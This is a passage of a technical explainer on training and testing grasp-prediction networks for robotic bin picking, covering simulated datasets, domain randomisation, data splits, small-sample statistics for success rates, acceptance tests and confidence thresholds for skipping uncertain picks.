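On a real two-armed robot, the network succeeded in 93% of 80 attempts to grasp eight awkward 3D-printed shapes, after extra training on simulated grasps of those shapes. Without the extra training, it succeeded in 80% of 50 attempts on ten household objects that were not in its training data. With a better search for candidate grasps, it reached 94% in 100 attempts on 40 household objects. Every object lay alone on a table. The most common causes of failure were thin parts that the depth camera missed and collisions that the network did not recognise.

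### GraspFactory and GraspGen on real robots

GraspFactory contains 109 million successful grasps, with 12.2 million for a Franka gripper on 14,690 objects and 97.1 million for a Robotiq gripper on all 33,710 objects. Srinivas and colleagues trained a network on the Franka set, and 75% of its grasps on held-out GraspFactory objects succeeded in simulation. When they trained the same network on ACRONYM, an older simulated dataset, 8% of its grasps on those objects succeeded.

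For the main test on a real robot, the team placed eight industrial parts, such as a bolt and a gear, in three positions each and tried 30 grasps per position. The robot succeeded in 693 of 720 attempts (96%). It also succeeded in 47 of 50 attempts on ten other parts. The robot's Robotiq gripper had fingers 4 mm wider than those the network had trained for, so the result shows some tolerance to a change of gripper. But each part lay alone, and a separate program estimated its pose to place the network's grasps in the scene, so the test provides little evidence of how well the method would work on parts in a bin.

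Murali, Sundaralingam and colleagues (2025), in *GraspGen*, simulated 53 million grasps on 8,515 objects with three grippers. Their system uses one network to propose grasps and a second to score them. The generator made mistakes that were missing from the original dataset, such as grasps in which the gripper would slightly penetrate the object. They therefore simulated the generator's own proposals and trained the scoring network on the outcomes. Training it on the original dataset alone gave a clearly worse ranking of grasps. Executing thousands of bad grasps on a real robot for this purpose would be impractical for a factory, but simulating them takes only computing time.

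The team tested the system on a real arm with one depth camera, against two existing systems:

| Setting | GraspGen | M2T2 | AnyGrasp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single objects | 90.5% | 81.0% | 85.7% |
| Several objects on a table | 83.3% | 75.0% | 83.3% |
| Basket | 80.0% | 40.0% | 42.9% |
| Shelf | 71.4% | 14.3% | 42.9% |
| Average | 81.3% | 52.6% | 63.7% |

Murali and colleagues give percentages without counts. All three shelf percentages are multiples of one seventh, so each system may have made as few as seven picks in that test. M2T2 was also at a disadvantage because the team used a version trained for another gripper and shifted its grasps to compensate.

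The 96% for GraspFactory and the 81.3% for GraspGen do not show which dataset is better, because the objects, scenes and grippers all differed. The survey *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) reports the same problem with robotic hands, for which there is still no shared real-world test.

### Domain randomisation

The usual remedy for the sim-to-real gap is domain randomisation. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) gave simulated scenes random, unrealistic textures so that real images would fall within the variation the network was trained on. A detector trained only on these simulated images located real objects to within 1.5 cm, accurately enough for grasping in clutter.

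Let ξ stand for the simulator's settings, such as lighting, friction and the number of parts. Training then minimises

randomised training error = average over random ξ of ℓ(f(x_ξ; w), y_ξ)

where x_ξ and y_ξ are the image and label that the simulator produces with those settings. What the network learns depends on whether a setting shows in the image. It can learn to ignore a change in lighting, but it has no way of seeing friction, so it can only learn how often a grasp holds over the whole range of friction coefficients.

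#### Missing depth on shiny metal

A structured-light camera measures depth by projecting patterns of light. Polished steel reflects too much of that light into the camera in some places and too little in others, which leaves holes in the depth image. In *Bin Picking of Reflective Steel Parts using a Dual-Resolution Convolutional Neural Network*, Dyrstad, Bakken and colleagues reproduced these holes in simulation. They rendered a brightness image along with each depth image and kept a depth value only if the pixel's brightness lay between two limits. With limits of 20 and 227, for example, pixels with a brightness of 12 or 240 lose their depth values. The researchers randomly varied the limits from image to image, along with the number, size, position and reflectivity of the parts and the position of the camera.

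The network trained on 400,000 simulated examples and no real ones. The team then tested it on a robot with a suction cup, which had to empty six boxes of 30 small steel cylinders each. While a box held 21 to 30 parts, the robot succeeded in 81% of its picks, compared with 82% in simulation. Near the bottom of the box, it did much worse than in simulation. Judged only on where it placed the cup, the network succeeded on 95% of simulated images and 85% of real ones.

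Dyrstad and colleagues trace the difference to several faults in the simulation. Real depth images had more holes, where depth values were missing, than simulated ones. The real gripper's shape differed from the virtual one, and a wrong weight distribution meant that too few simulated parts landed with their open end up. They did not train a network without the simulated holes, so it is unknown how much of the result the holes account for.

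#### Friction

Suppose the simulator draws the friction coefficient μ evenly between 0.2 and 0.8. The skewed grasp on the bracket holds whenever μ exceeds 0.33, which is 78% of the time, while a grasp with both fingers square to the sides passes the friction-cone test every time. The network learns to score the square grasp higher, and that ranking is right for any friction. However, its 78% score for the skewed grasp is based on the simulator's range of μ, not on friction in the plant. On oily brackets with μ = 0.3, the skewed grasp would always slip.

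It helps to measure before randomising. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) describes the usual order, in which engineers first calibrate the simulator to the real system and then vary the settings around the calibrated values. Friction is easy to measure. An engineer lays a bracket on a plate covered with the finger-pad material and tilts the plate until the bracket slides. The friction coefficient μ is the tangent of that angle, φ. If brackets from several deliveries slide at between 17 and 27 degrees, μ lies between about 0.31 and 0.51, and the simulator can draw from a slightly wider range.

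#### Soft contact

GraspFactory's simulation treats every object as rigid and gives all objects the same mass and friction. Real finger pads mould around an edge, which spreads the force and helps to stop the part from twisting. Randomising the simulator's existing quantities can't add a bending pad to a rigid model. Engineers can compensate by raising the friction coefficient, μ. Töper and colleagues set μ to 0.9 in their geometric test because their gripper has a flexible surface, and this higher value widens the friction cone to 42 degrees. But a single coefficient can't describe how a pad behaves on both a flat face and a sharp edge.

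Suction raises the same problem. Dyrstad and colleagues did not simulate the vacuum and counted a simulated pick as successful if the cup's position and angle were close enough. On the real robot, small errors in either sometimes broke the seal.

#### Clutter

Simulators can drop any number of parts into a bin, and randomising the number and starting positions gives an unlimited supply of different piles. Töper and colleagues note that simulators are still weak at modelling the contacts between parts in a real pile.

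GraspGen trains on single objects, which avoids simulating piles. When the robot is in use, another network first cuts the target object out of the image. The cutout is often slightly too wide and includes a few background points, and early versions of GraspGen confidently proposed grasps on them. Murali and colleagues solved this by randomly widening the cutouts during training. They considered this and other randomisation, such as varying the camera's viewpoint, crucial for transfer to the real robot.

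### What more simulated grasps can't fix

Adding simulated grasps shrinks only the first term of the learning-curve formula, error = a · n^(−b) + c, and error caused by a fault in the simulator is part of c. For example, GraspIT uses a friction coefficient of 1.0 for every object, which makes φ 45 degrees. If the real coefficient is 0.5, the simulator may label many grasps that lean by between 26.6 and 45 degrees as good when they would slip. A network trained on 2 billion grasps labelled this way reproduces the wrong boundary more precisely than one trained on 2 million.

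GraspIT also gives every object the density of water. A steel bracket that weighs 1 kg would weigh about 130 g in the simulator, so some grasps that hold it in simulation would drop it in the plant. Koch and colleagues list such material properties among the dataset's limitations, and they have not yet tested a network trained on the dataset.

A simulated test set can't reveal these faults, because its labels contain the same errors. Randomising a parameter helps only if the range includes the true value, and a range that is much too wide teaches the network to avoid grasps that would work in the plant.

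*MolmoB0T* (2026), however, trained robots on 1.7 million simulated demonstrations and no real data, and the robots then handled unfamiliar objects in unfamiliar real rooms. The developers conclude that the main obstacle is a lack of large and varied simulations, rather than a gap between simulation and reality that can't be closed. This fits the GraspFactory result, where a more varied set of shapes raised success from 8% to 75%. Both experiments show the benefit of varied objects and scenes, not of more grasps with the same wrong friction. A bracket cell should gain less from scale, because it handles only one shape and its last percentage points of success depend on contact physics.

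### Real and simulated data compared

A fair comparison of real and simulated data would train the same network on each and test both versions on the same real objects. Mahler and colleagues came close to this. They trained one copy of their network on 400 real grasp attempts, 50 for each of the eight printed shapes, and another on 189,000 simulated grasps of the same shapes. The first succeeded in 80% of attempts on those shapes and the second in 83%, each with a margin of error of about 9 points. On the ten household objects they scored 68% and 74%, which is also too close to show which was better. For known objects, 400 real attempts, which the bracket cell could make in an hour, therefore worked about as well as 189,000 simulated ones. Simulation did better when it covered 1,500 objects, more than anyone could have collected in an hour.

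The Manufacturing Technology Centre (MTC), a British research organisation, tested vacuum picking on objects including sheet-metal parts, fruit and cosmetics containers. The model trained on hand-labelled data succeeded in 92% of attempted picks, and the model trained only on simulated data succeeded in 94%. Telling these rates apart would take roughly 1,250 picks with each model, and MTC does not publish its trial count, so the result supports the claim that simulation did about as well, but not that it did better. The hand-labelled data also came from an existing public dataset, not from MTC's own objects.

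Real data did better in experiments on heavy clutter. For *GraspClutter6D*, Back, Lee and colleagues (2025) photographed 1,000 real scenes in bins, on shelves and on tables, with an average of 14 objects per image, most of them partly hidden. They then trained Contact-GraspNet on three datasets: simulated scenes of 8 to 12 ACRONYM objects standing apart on a table, real but fairly tidy tables from GraspNet-1Billion, and their own cluttered scenes. The version trained on real clutter did best, both in simulation and on a real robot. It still succeeded in only 67.9% of grasps in scenes of 15 piled objects, according to Töper and colleagues.

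The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of real data, since it included no simulated scenes as crowded as the real ones. GraspClutter6D is also only partly real. The network trained on depth images of real piles, but the grasp labels didn't come from physical contact. People aligned scanned models of the objects with the images, and software then computed 9.3 billion labels with a friction-based formula.

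Sundermeyer, Mousavian and colleagues (2021) trained Contact-GraspNet entirely in simulation, on 17 million grasps, and reported over 90% success on unfamiliar objects in less demanding clutter. AnyGrasp learned from real images of tabletops and matched GraspGen on a table, but fell far behind it in baskets and on shelves. In both cases, how closely the training scenes resembled the test scenes seems to have mattered more than whether the training scenes were real.

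### When to mix in real picks, and how many

*Vision-Language-Action in Robotics* (2026), a survey of robot datasets, describes the common practice of pretraining on simulated data and using real data for the final calibration. A small real set is most useful when the network does clearly worse on real picks than on new simulated ones. Dyrstad and colleagues' network, for example, scored 85% on real picks and 95% on simulated ones. If the network does equally badly on both, engineers need to improve the simulated training, which they can do without using the robot.

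The best proportion depends on how wrong the simulator is and how many real picks there are. Suppose a certain grasp really holds 80% of the time and the simulator puts it at 90%, an error of B = 0.10. The engineers also estimate the rate from n real attempts, with variance V = 0.8 · 0.2 / n. If they average the two estimates and give the real one a weight α, the expected squared error is

α²V + (1 − α)²B²

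which is smallest when α = B² / (B² + V). With 4 real attempts, α is 0.20. With 25 it is 0.61, and with 400 it is 0.96. At 25 attempts, the typical error of the combined estimate is 6 points, compared with 8 for the real attempts alone and 10 for the simulator.

Nobody knows B in advance for a whole network, so engineers have to find the proportion of real picks by trial. The training program can fill a fixed share of every batch with real picks, because 700 real picks simply pooled with a million simulated grasps would make up 0.07% of the training error and have almost no effect. The engineers train one network at each of several shares, say 0, 10, 25 and 50%, and choose between them using real validation picks from piles not used in training.

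If real picks make up a large share of each batch, the network may memorise them. With batches of 128 and a real share of 25%, for example, 10,000 training steps use each of the 700 real picks about 460 times. Augmenting the real picks and stopping early both reduce this risk. With only 150 validation picks, several shares will probably score about the same, and it is then sensible to choose one from the middle of that group instead of the one with the highest score.

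## Testing with few objects and few trials

A plant with 1,000 recorded picks has to use them both to train a network and to test it. How the engineers divide the picks matters as much as how many they have, because a badly chosen test set can give a high score to a network that will fail in production.

### Splitting by pile, object, type or site

The simplest way to split a dataset is to assign images to training and test sets at random. Suppose the camera takes ten images of each pile of brackets while the robot works through it, and 80% of all images go into training. For any test image, the chance that none of the other nine images of its pile is in the training set is 0.2⁹, or about one in two million. Practically every test image has near-copies in the training data, so a network can score well by remembering how picks from that pile turned out. Researchers call this overlap data leakage.

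To prevent it, engineers keep related images on the same side of the split. Which images count as related depends on what will be new when the robot is in use:

| What stays together | What the test score estimates | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (images split at random) | Success on more images of the same piles | Hardly anyone |
| All images of a pile | Success on new piles of a known part | The bracket cell |
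| All images of an object | Success on new objects similar to known ones | A warehouse adding products to its range |
| All objects of a similar shape | Success on new kinds of object | A workshop taking on a new customer's castings |
| All data from a site | Success in another plant, with its own cameras and lighting | A supplier of ready-trained networks |

Scores usually fall from one row to the next, and so does the number of independent test cases. A supplier with a million images from three plants has only three test cases for the last row.

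### The Cornell grasping dataset

For years, researchers compared grasping networks on the Cornell dataset. According to *Robotic Grasp Detection using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016), it holds 885 images of 240 objects, with 5,110 rectangles marking good grasps and 2,909 marking bad ones for a gripper with two parallel plates. Papers usually report one score for a random split by image and one for a split by object. Both come from five-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into five parts and tests on each part in turn after training on the other four.

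Redmon and Angelova (2014), in *Real-Time Grasp Detection Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained one network to predict a grasp and name the object's category, such as "bottle" or "shoe". Ghazaei, Laina and colleagues (2018), in *Dealing with Ambiguity in Robotic Grasping via Multiple Predictions*, added a third split that kept all objects of a similar shape together, for example all the hats.

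| Network and task | Split by image | Split by object | Split by shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redmon and Angelova, naming the category | 90.0% | 61.5% | – |
| Redmon and Angelova, best grasp network | 88.0% | 87.1% | – |
| Ghazaei and colleagues, one predicted grasp | 83.3% | 81.0% | 73.7% |
| Ghazaei and colleagues, best of ten predicted grasps | 91.5% | 90.1% | 86.2% |

The network was much worse at naming the category of new objects, so the random split had let it rely on objects it had already seen. Yet its grasp scores barely changed. Redmon and Angelova suggest this is because many of the objects are similar, such as several pairs of sunglasses that differ slightly in shape and colour. The split by object therefore tests little more than the split by image. When Ghazaei and colleagues removed the similar shapes from training, the score of their simpler network fell by a further 7 points.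 They used two folds for this split instead of five, so its scores are less certain.

#### What the rectangle metric counts as a grasp

A predicted grasp counts as correct on Cornell if its angle is within 30 degrees of a labelled good grasp and the area the two rectangles share is more than 25% of the total area they cover. Researchers lowered the overlap threshold from 50% because one label can represent many good grasps, such as all those along a pen.

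If the bracket is 30 mm wide, the gripper opens to 50 mm, and the labelled grasp is centred on the bracket, a predicted grasp 25 mm to the side counts as correct. The two rectangles share 25 mm of a combined 75 mm, an overlap of 33%, but on the robot one finger would come down on the middle of the bracket. The metric can also be too strict, since the labels don't include every good grasp. Some predictions that Redmon and Angelova had to count as wrong, such as one on a can opener, might have worked.

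In *Evaluating Gaussian Grasp Maps for Generative Grasping Models*, Prew, Breckon and colleagues found that the network with the best score on the rectangle metric was not the best at lifting objects. They tested on 5,449 images from Jacquard, a larger simulated dataset whose makers also provide a simulated robot arm to try out predicted grasps. The network with the best score reached 94.66% on the metric, but the arm lifted the object in only 85.69% of cases. When the same network was trained on labels that favoured the centre of each grasp, it scored slightly lower on the metric (93.98%), but the arm lifted the object more often (87.94%).

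Published scores on the Cornell dataset have come close to 100%. Prew and colleagues cite 98.6%, and *GraspNet* (2019) cites over 99%. At 98.6%, a network misses about 12 of the 885 images, which leaves too few errors to tell good networks apart. The scores also predict little about how well a robot will pick parts from a bin, because each image shows a single object, many test objects resemble training objects, and no robot tries the grasps.

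### Cross-validation and the choice among many models

Suppose the bracket cell has 700 picks from 70 piles. With five folds of 14 piles each, every pick gets a prediction from a network that was not trained on its pile, and the score is based on all 700 picks instead of 150. This is especially useful when failures are rare. If 1% of picks fail, a random test set of 150 has a 22% chance of containing no failures.

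Cross-validation measures how well a training recipe works, not how well one particular network performs. The engineers normally train the final network on all 700 picks, which leaves no recorded picks to test it on, so its first independent test is on the robot.

A small validation set becomes misleading when engineers use it to choose among many models. Suppose 20 networks all have a true error rate of 10%, and their mistakes are independent. On 150 validation picks, each makes 15 mistakes on average, but the best of the 20 typically makes only eight or nine by chance. The engineers would choose that one and believe its error rate was about 6%. The real effect is usually smaller, because networks trained on the same data tend to make the same mistakes, but it grows as engineers try more settings.

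Nested cross-validation tests each model on data that was not used to choose its settings. For each of the five outer folds, the engineers run a second cross-validation within the other four to choose the settings, then train a model on all four and test it on the outer fold. With ten candidate settings and five inner folds, this takes 255 training runs, which is feasible for boosted trees but slow for a large network. *Dictionary Learning for Robotic Grasp Recognition and Detection* (2016) used this method on Cornell because earlier papers did not specify which examples they used to tune their settings, so nobody could reproduce the comparison.

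Prachandabhanu, Bakthavatchalam and Dalm (2023), in *An efficient bin picking using deep learning with a minimal dataset*, used 74 images to train and test a network that marks the surfaces of blocks and prisms in a bin. They used 90% of the images for training and about four images (5%) each for validation and testing, and kept the version that did best on the validation images. They judged the system suitable because it scored 95% on six example images, in which it found 59 of 64 objects. At least two of the six must have come from outside the test set. The result is a reasonable sign that the method can work on those blocks, but it gives little information about how often it will fail.

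Results also vary by chance with the random starting weights and the order of the examples, which both depend on a number called the seed. If one training recipe scores 86%, 91% and 93% with three seeds and another scores 89%, 92% and 92%, their averages differ by one point, but runs of the same recipe differ by up to seven. These scores give no reason to prefer either recipe. A plant that can't do the 30 runs per setting that Bornschein and colleagues did on their smaller datasets should do at least three to five before it changes its recipe for a gain of a point or two.

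### Reading a count of real picks

Amazon can compare networks by their AUC on tens of thousands of recorded picks. A small plant often has to judge a robot by a few dozen new ones. If it succeeds in s of n picks, the observed success rate is p̂ = s/n, and the Wilson interval gives a range of true success rates that fit this result:

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For a 95% interval, z is 1.96. With 50 successes in 50 picks, p̂ is 1 and the lower limit simplifies to 1 / (1 + 3.84/50) = 92.9%. A robot that has never failed in 50 picks may therefore still fail on about 7% of future picks. The simpler textbook formula, p̂ ± z · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), gives a zero-width interval here, which wrongly implies that the robot never fails.

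| Successes | Observed rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% | 0–27.8% |
| 9 of 10 | 90% | 59.6–98.2% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% | 83.9–100% |
| 25 of 30 | 83.3% | 66.4–92.7% |
| 50 of 50 | 100% | 92.9–100% |
| 90 of 100 | 90% | 82.6–94.5% |
| 297 of 300 | 99% | 97.1–99.7% |

Most published tests are in the upper half of this table. Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, surveyed 113 papers on robotic hands and found that only 70 give the number of trials behind a success rate. Among papers that report trials per task or condition, the most common number is ten, and the median since 2024 has been about 20. *RoboLab* (2026) recommends at least 100 trials per task to tell apart robots whose success rates differ by less than 10 percentage points. Abuelsamen gives the same number for measuring one success rate to within 10 percentage points.

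Proving that failures are rare takes far more. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failure in n picks is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that p is below 1%, this chance has to be at most 5% when p is 1%:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1

The robot therefore needs 299 picks without a failure, or 45 minutes at the bracket cell's pace. For a failure rate below 0.1%, it needs 2,995 picks, or seven and a half hours. The cell's own limit of one stop in 630 attempts takes 1,886 picks without a stop. (The Wilson interval puts the limit after 299 clean picks at 1.3% and not 1%, because it allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end instead of 5% at one end.)

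Such a test can continue after a failure, but it needs more picks. To show a failure rate below 1%, the robot needs 473 picks if it fails once and 628 if it fails twice. The engineers have to set these numbers before the test, because a robot that fails 0.5% of the time, well within the limit, has only a 22% chance of making 299 picks without a failure.

### Picks of the same object are not independent

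All these calculations treat picks as independent. But picks of the same awkward part tend to fail together, as do picks from the same pile or on a day when the suction cups are worn. *Physical AI* (2026) also lists shared setups and operators as causes, and notes that if sites differ a lot, testing at more sites may be more useful than training with more seeds.

In a real-robot test by Prew and colleagues, a cheap arm tried to pick up each of 49 3D-printed shapes 20 times and succeeded in 77% of the 980 attempts. Success on single shapes ranged from 30% to 100%. If the attempts were independent, the margin of error would be ±2.6 percentage points. Calculating it from the spread between shapes gives ±4.8 points, the same margin as for about 290 independent attempts. In the formula for clustered data, this corresponds to a ρ of about 0.12. The shapes deliberately range from easy to hard, so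 success rates may vary less among ordinary parts.

The number of objects matters more than the number of picks for a claim about new objects. Abuelsamen proposes 20 unseen objects with five trials each as a first screening, and 93 objects for a success rate accurate to about 10 percentage points. Engineers can calculate a 95% confidence interval for the success rate by bootstrapping. They draw 20 objects at random from the 20 tested, allowing repeats, then redraw each drawn object's trials in the same way and calculate the average success rate. They do this thousands of times and take the middle 95% of the averages as the interval. *HandsOn* (2026) applies this two-level method to tasks and trials in a simulated benchmark.

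When one pick changes the conditions for the next, the whole run of picks should count as one observation. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a simulated factory benchmark, counts runs this way. Its robots do one job after another without a reset, so a badly placed part can spoil later jobs. In a bin, a failed pick can likewise push the next bracket against the wall.

Testers also need to check what the software counts as a success. *Closed-Loop Physics-Based Manipulation Evaluation at a Commodity Price* (2026) found that 5 of 200 simulated test scenes registered a success after about 0.3 seconds, before the robot had done anything, so a robot that never moved would have scored 2.5%. The team excluded these scenes and watched a recording of every claimed success. The equivalent check on a real gripper is to close it a few dozen times while empty and see whether the sensor ever reports a part.

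### Comparing two models

Li and colleagues' warning about Robin applies to any plant comparing a new model with its old one. If the plant tests one after the other, conditions may change in between. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot that folded a shirt in 13 of 20 attempts. After somebody reorganised the laboratory, the same model failed all 8 attempts from the same starting positions.

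Some researchers recommend testing the two models being compared in one session, in mixed order and from the same starting positions, which the tester can match by laying a stored photograph over the live camera image. The person who judges the outcomes should not know which model is running. The team should also write down in advance what counts as a success. When three of the researchers watched a robot pour ice into a sink and then tip the cup over on the table, two called it a failure and one a success.

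Testing both models on the same scenes also allows a more sensitive comparison. Scenes where both succeed or both fail don't show which is better, so McNemar's test uses only the scenes where the results differ. If the models were equally good, each of these would be a coin flip. *Beyond the End-Effector* (2026) compared two methods on four tasks, such as closing a tap, using the same 40 placements for both. In the harder condition, the new method alone succeeded on 19 placements and the old one alone on 1. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 4 times in 100,000. In the easier condition the counts were 11 and 4, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance 12% of the time, so the test did not show a difference.

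Abuelsamen calculates that reliably detecting a difference of 20 percentage points takes 57 such pairs, if the two models' results differ on 30% of scenes. The difference between two good pickers is much smaller. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a failure rate of 1% from one of 0.5%, a plant needs about 4,700 picks per model, or nearly 12 hours each.

A pile can't be restored exactly after the robot has disturbed it, so two models can't be tested on identical piles. Switching models after every pick gives both the same kinds of pile, but a model that takes the easy brackets leaves the hard ones for the other. It is fairer to switch after each full bin, in random order, and to count bins as well as picks.

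The Toyota Research Institute followed most of these rules on a large scale in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (TRI LBM Team, 2025). The team ran about 1,800 real trials, blind and in random order, with 50 for each task, model and condition. It made the tasks hard enough for success rates near 50%, since two models that both succeed almost every time are difficult to tell apart. Its intervals describe the particular networks it tested and don't show how much the results would change if the team trained the same model again.

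#### Deciding when to stop

False discoveries become more likely when testers look at the results after 20 trials and add more if the difference is not yet convincing. If two models are equally good and the tester applies an ordinary test with a 5% error rate at five evenly spaced points during the trials, the chance of finding a difference at least once is about 14%.

A sequential test allows the tester to check the results after every trial, because its thresholds account for the repeated checks. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) developed one called STEP in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* For two versions of a towel-folding model that succeeded in 56% and 92% of 50 trials, STEP would have reached a decision after 19 to 23 trials with each. For two models that placed a carrot on a plate in 68% and 76% of 100 trials, it reached no decision, because the difference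 was too small to detect in that many trials.

A newer method can also use partial success, for example half a point if the robot lifts the part but drops it on the way. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, calculate a running score X that starts at 1. After each pair of trials, they multiply it by

1 + ξ · (score of the new model − score of the old model)

where ξ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends only on earlier trials. If X ever reaches 20, they conclude that the new model is better. With ξ fixed at 0.5, for instance, a pair that only the new model wins multiplies X by 1.5, and one that only the old model wins halves it, so eight straight wins are enough (1.5⁸ = 25.6). If the new model is no better, X does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The method needed up to 70% fewer trials than tests of a fixed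 size. Abuelsamen cites a difference that took 80 trials to establish with success or failure alone and 18 with graded scores. For more than two models, *AnyRank* (2026) offers a sequential test that ranks them.

### An acceptance test for 20 part types

Suppose a supplier promises that fewer than 1% of pick attempts will need a person, and the plant has 20 part types. The plant and the supplier agree on this test before the cell arrives:

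| Item | Plan |
|---|---|
| Part types | All 20, in random order |
| Piles | 12 per type: four in a full bin, four in a half-full bin and four with only the last few parts |
| Attempts | 5 per pile, so 60 per type and 1,200 in all |
| Time | 3 hours of picking and about 4 hours of tipping out piles |
| What counts as a stop | Any event after which a person has to act, including cases where the robot finds no pick |
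| Pass | At most 5 stops in total and at most 2 with any one type |

The plan includes nearly empty bins because a robot can do much worse near the bottom of a bin, as Dyrstad and colleagues' robot did. Limiting each pile to five attempts keeps the picks fairly independent.

If all 1,200 attempts were independent, the plant could allow six stops and still have less than a 5% chance of accepting a cell with a 1% stop rate. With a ρ of 0.1 within piles, that chance rises to about 8%, so the plan allows only five. The chances of passing are then roughly as follows:

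| True stop rate | Chance of at most 5 stops |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% |
| 0.25% | 88% |
| 0.5% | 47% |
| 1% | 4% |

A supplier whose cell stops on 0.5% of attempts has kept the promise but still fails this test about half the time. A longer test would be fairer to the supplier but would take more hours of picking.

The limit of two stops per part type catches types the robot can't handle. A type that caused stops in 10% of attempts would exceed the limit in 95% of tests. But with only 60 attempts per type, a type with no stops could still have a true stop rate of up to 4.9%, at 95% confidence.

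If the 20 types are equally common, a pass shows with 95% confidence that the stop rate is below 1%. If one type makes up half of production, it should also get half of the attempts. The result applies only to the deliveries, lighting and finger pads used that day, so it helps to test parts from several deliveries.

The test gives much weaker evidence about a 21st part type. Suppose the 20 types are a random sample of the types the plant will ever handle, the supplier trained on none of them, and the robot copes with all 20. The plant can be 95% confident only that the robot will cope with at least 86% of types. Raising the 86% to 95% at the same confidence would take 59 types without a failure. If the supplier trained the network on the same 20 types, the result is no evidence about new ones.

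The plant also has to limit repeat tests. A cell with a 1% stop rate has a 4% chance of passing a single test, but an 11% chance of passing at least one of three. After a failed test, the supplier should explain what it has changed, and the plant should use fresh piles and stricter limits for any retest.

A pass also doesn't show that the cell meets the limit of one stop in 630 attempts, which 95% availability requires. Even 1,200 attempts without a stop would show only that the stop rate is below one in 400. The first full day of production, with about 7,200 attempts, can show that the cell meets the limit under that day's conditions if no more than five attempts end in a stop.

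## Running the model and learning from its failed picks

Even after a robot cell passes its acceptance test, it will eventually encounter a pile unlike any in the network's training data, and the network will still score every candidate grasp. The engineers have to decide beforehand which scores are too low to act on and what the robot should do instead.

### When to refuse a pick

The robot normally attempts the candidate with the highest score, so a threshold matters only when even the best score is low. Suppose that grasp has a probability s of holding, a failure costs C seconds on average, and the alternative costs R seconds. Refusing pays if

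(1 − s) · C > R

If one failure in twenty needs a person for 300 seconds and the others take 3 seconds to recover from, the average time lost per failure, C, is about 27 seconds, including the 9 seconds spent on the failed attempt. If a second camera image takes 2 seconds and usually reveals a safe grasp, the robot should take that image instead of attempting any pick whose chance of success, s, is below about 93%. Calling a person takes far longer than an average failure, so the robot should do it only when it has no other option or when a failure could damage something.

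The rule depends on accurate probabilities. *When to Act*, a 2026 paper on assistive robots, shows that if the model's stated confidence above the threshold is wrong by at most ε, the success rate of the accepted actions can't fall much below the threshold minus ε. With a 93% threshold and an error of at most 3 points, at least about 90% of accepted picks should succeed. Temperature scaling on held-out picks helps keep ε small.

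With few labels, engineers can't prove much about how a threshold will perform. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained an image classifier that was wrong on 7.1% of its test photographs, then looked for a threshold that would keep the error rate among accepted photographs below 5%. With 1,000 labelled photographs for choosing the threshold, the best rule, which used only the network's output probabilities, accepted 84.8% of the test photographs, and 2.05% of those were wrong. Adding the distance from familiar examples made the results worse, and with 250 labelled photographs that version could not guarantee the 5% limit at any threshold.

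Comparing many thresholds also weakens the guarantee, as comparing many networks on a small validation set does. If 250 accepted examples contain no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is 1.2% for a single threshold fixed in advance, but 3.4% after correcting for comparing 315 rules, as Gogulapati did. A plant with a few hundred picks should therefore compare only two or three thresholds.

Model-based picking needs another signal because pose estimators tend to be overconfident. In *Consensus-Driven Uncertainty for Robotic Grasping based on RGB Perception*, Joyce, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran three estimators on the same image and used one to guide the grasp. A very small network then used the differences between that estimate and the other two to predict whether the grasp would succeed. They trained the network on labels from simulated grasps, and it predicted better when trained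 on all objects together than on each object separately.

*UNCLE-Grasp* (2026) applies a similar idea to strawberries hidden behind leaves. The system predicts several possible shapes for the hidden part of the fruit and scores the grasp for each. It attempts the grasp only if the average score minus a multiple of the spread is above zero. The multiple increases with leaf cover. With an average of 0.3 and a multiple of 2, the robot attempts the grasp if the spread is 0.1, which gives a result of 0.1, but not if the spread is 0.2, which gives −0.1.

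Some robots check their confidence throughout a movement, and a fixed threshold can make them stop a good attempt. In one example from *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), confidence dipped below the halting threshold while the gripper closed on a round bottle, then recovered once the robot held it. In other trials, halting at such a dip would have stopped a successful attempt. *When to Act* uses two thresholds to reduce needless switching. The system starts to act when confidence rises above the upper threshold and stops only when it falls below the lower one.

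If the camera can move, a better view may resolve the model's uncertainty. *Active Observation for Robust Visual Servoing in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) describes a robot whose second arm moves the camera while the working arm pauses. If confidence doesn't recover in time, both arms freeze.

### Why confidence fails on unfamiliar parts

Suppose the bracket network has learned that more space under the fingertips makes a grasp safer, and scores each grasp as x − 2, where x is that space in centimetres. In the training data x never exceeded 6, which gives a score of 4 and a predicted success probability of 98.2%. Then a new batch of polished brackets leaves holes in the depth image, and the software fills each hole with the distance to the bin floor. The network now receives x = 12 for a grasp with no space at all and predicts a 99.995% probability of success, so the pick passes a threshold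 of 93% or even 99%.

Nothing in the training data penalised that answer, because no training example had x = 12. Temperature scaling can't fix it, since the engineers chose the temperature using picks of matt brackets. The guarantee in *ShiftGuard* also assumes that future images come from the same source as the labelled ones.

Experiments on image classifiers show the same weakness. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019) made the first broad comparison of uncertainty estimates under distribution shift. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) tested classifiers on increasingly corrupted photographs, and a cancer detector on images from a hospital system it had not trained on. As the shift grew, refusing the least confident cases removed fewer of the errors. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that classification and confidence errors generally rise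 with shift, but that larger, more accurate networks are less affected. A pretrained network may therefore be the safer choice even if a small one scores as well on familiar parts.

### Detecting drift

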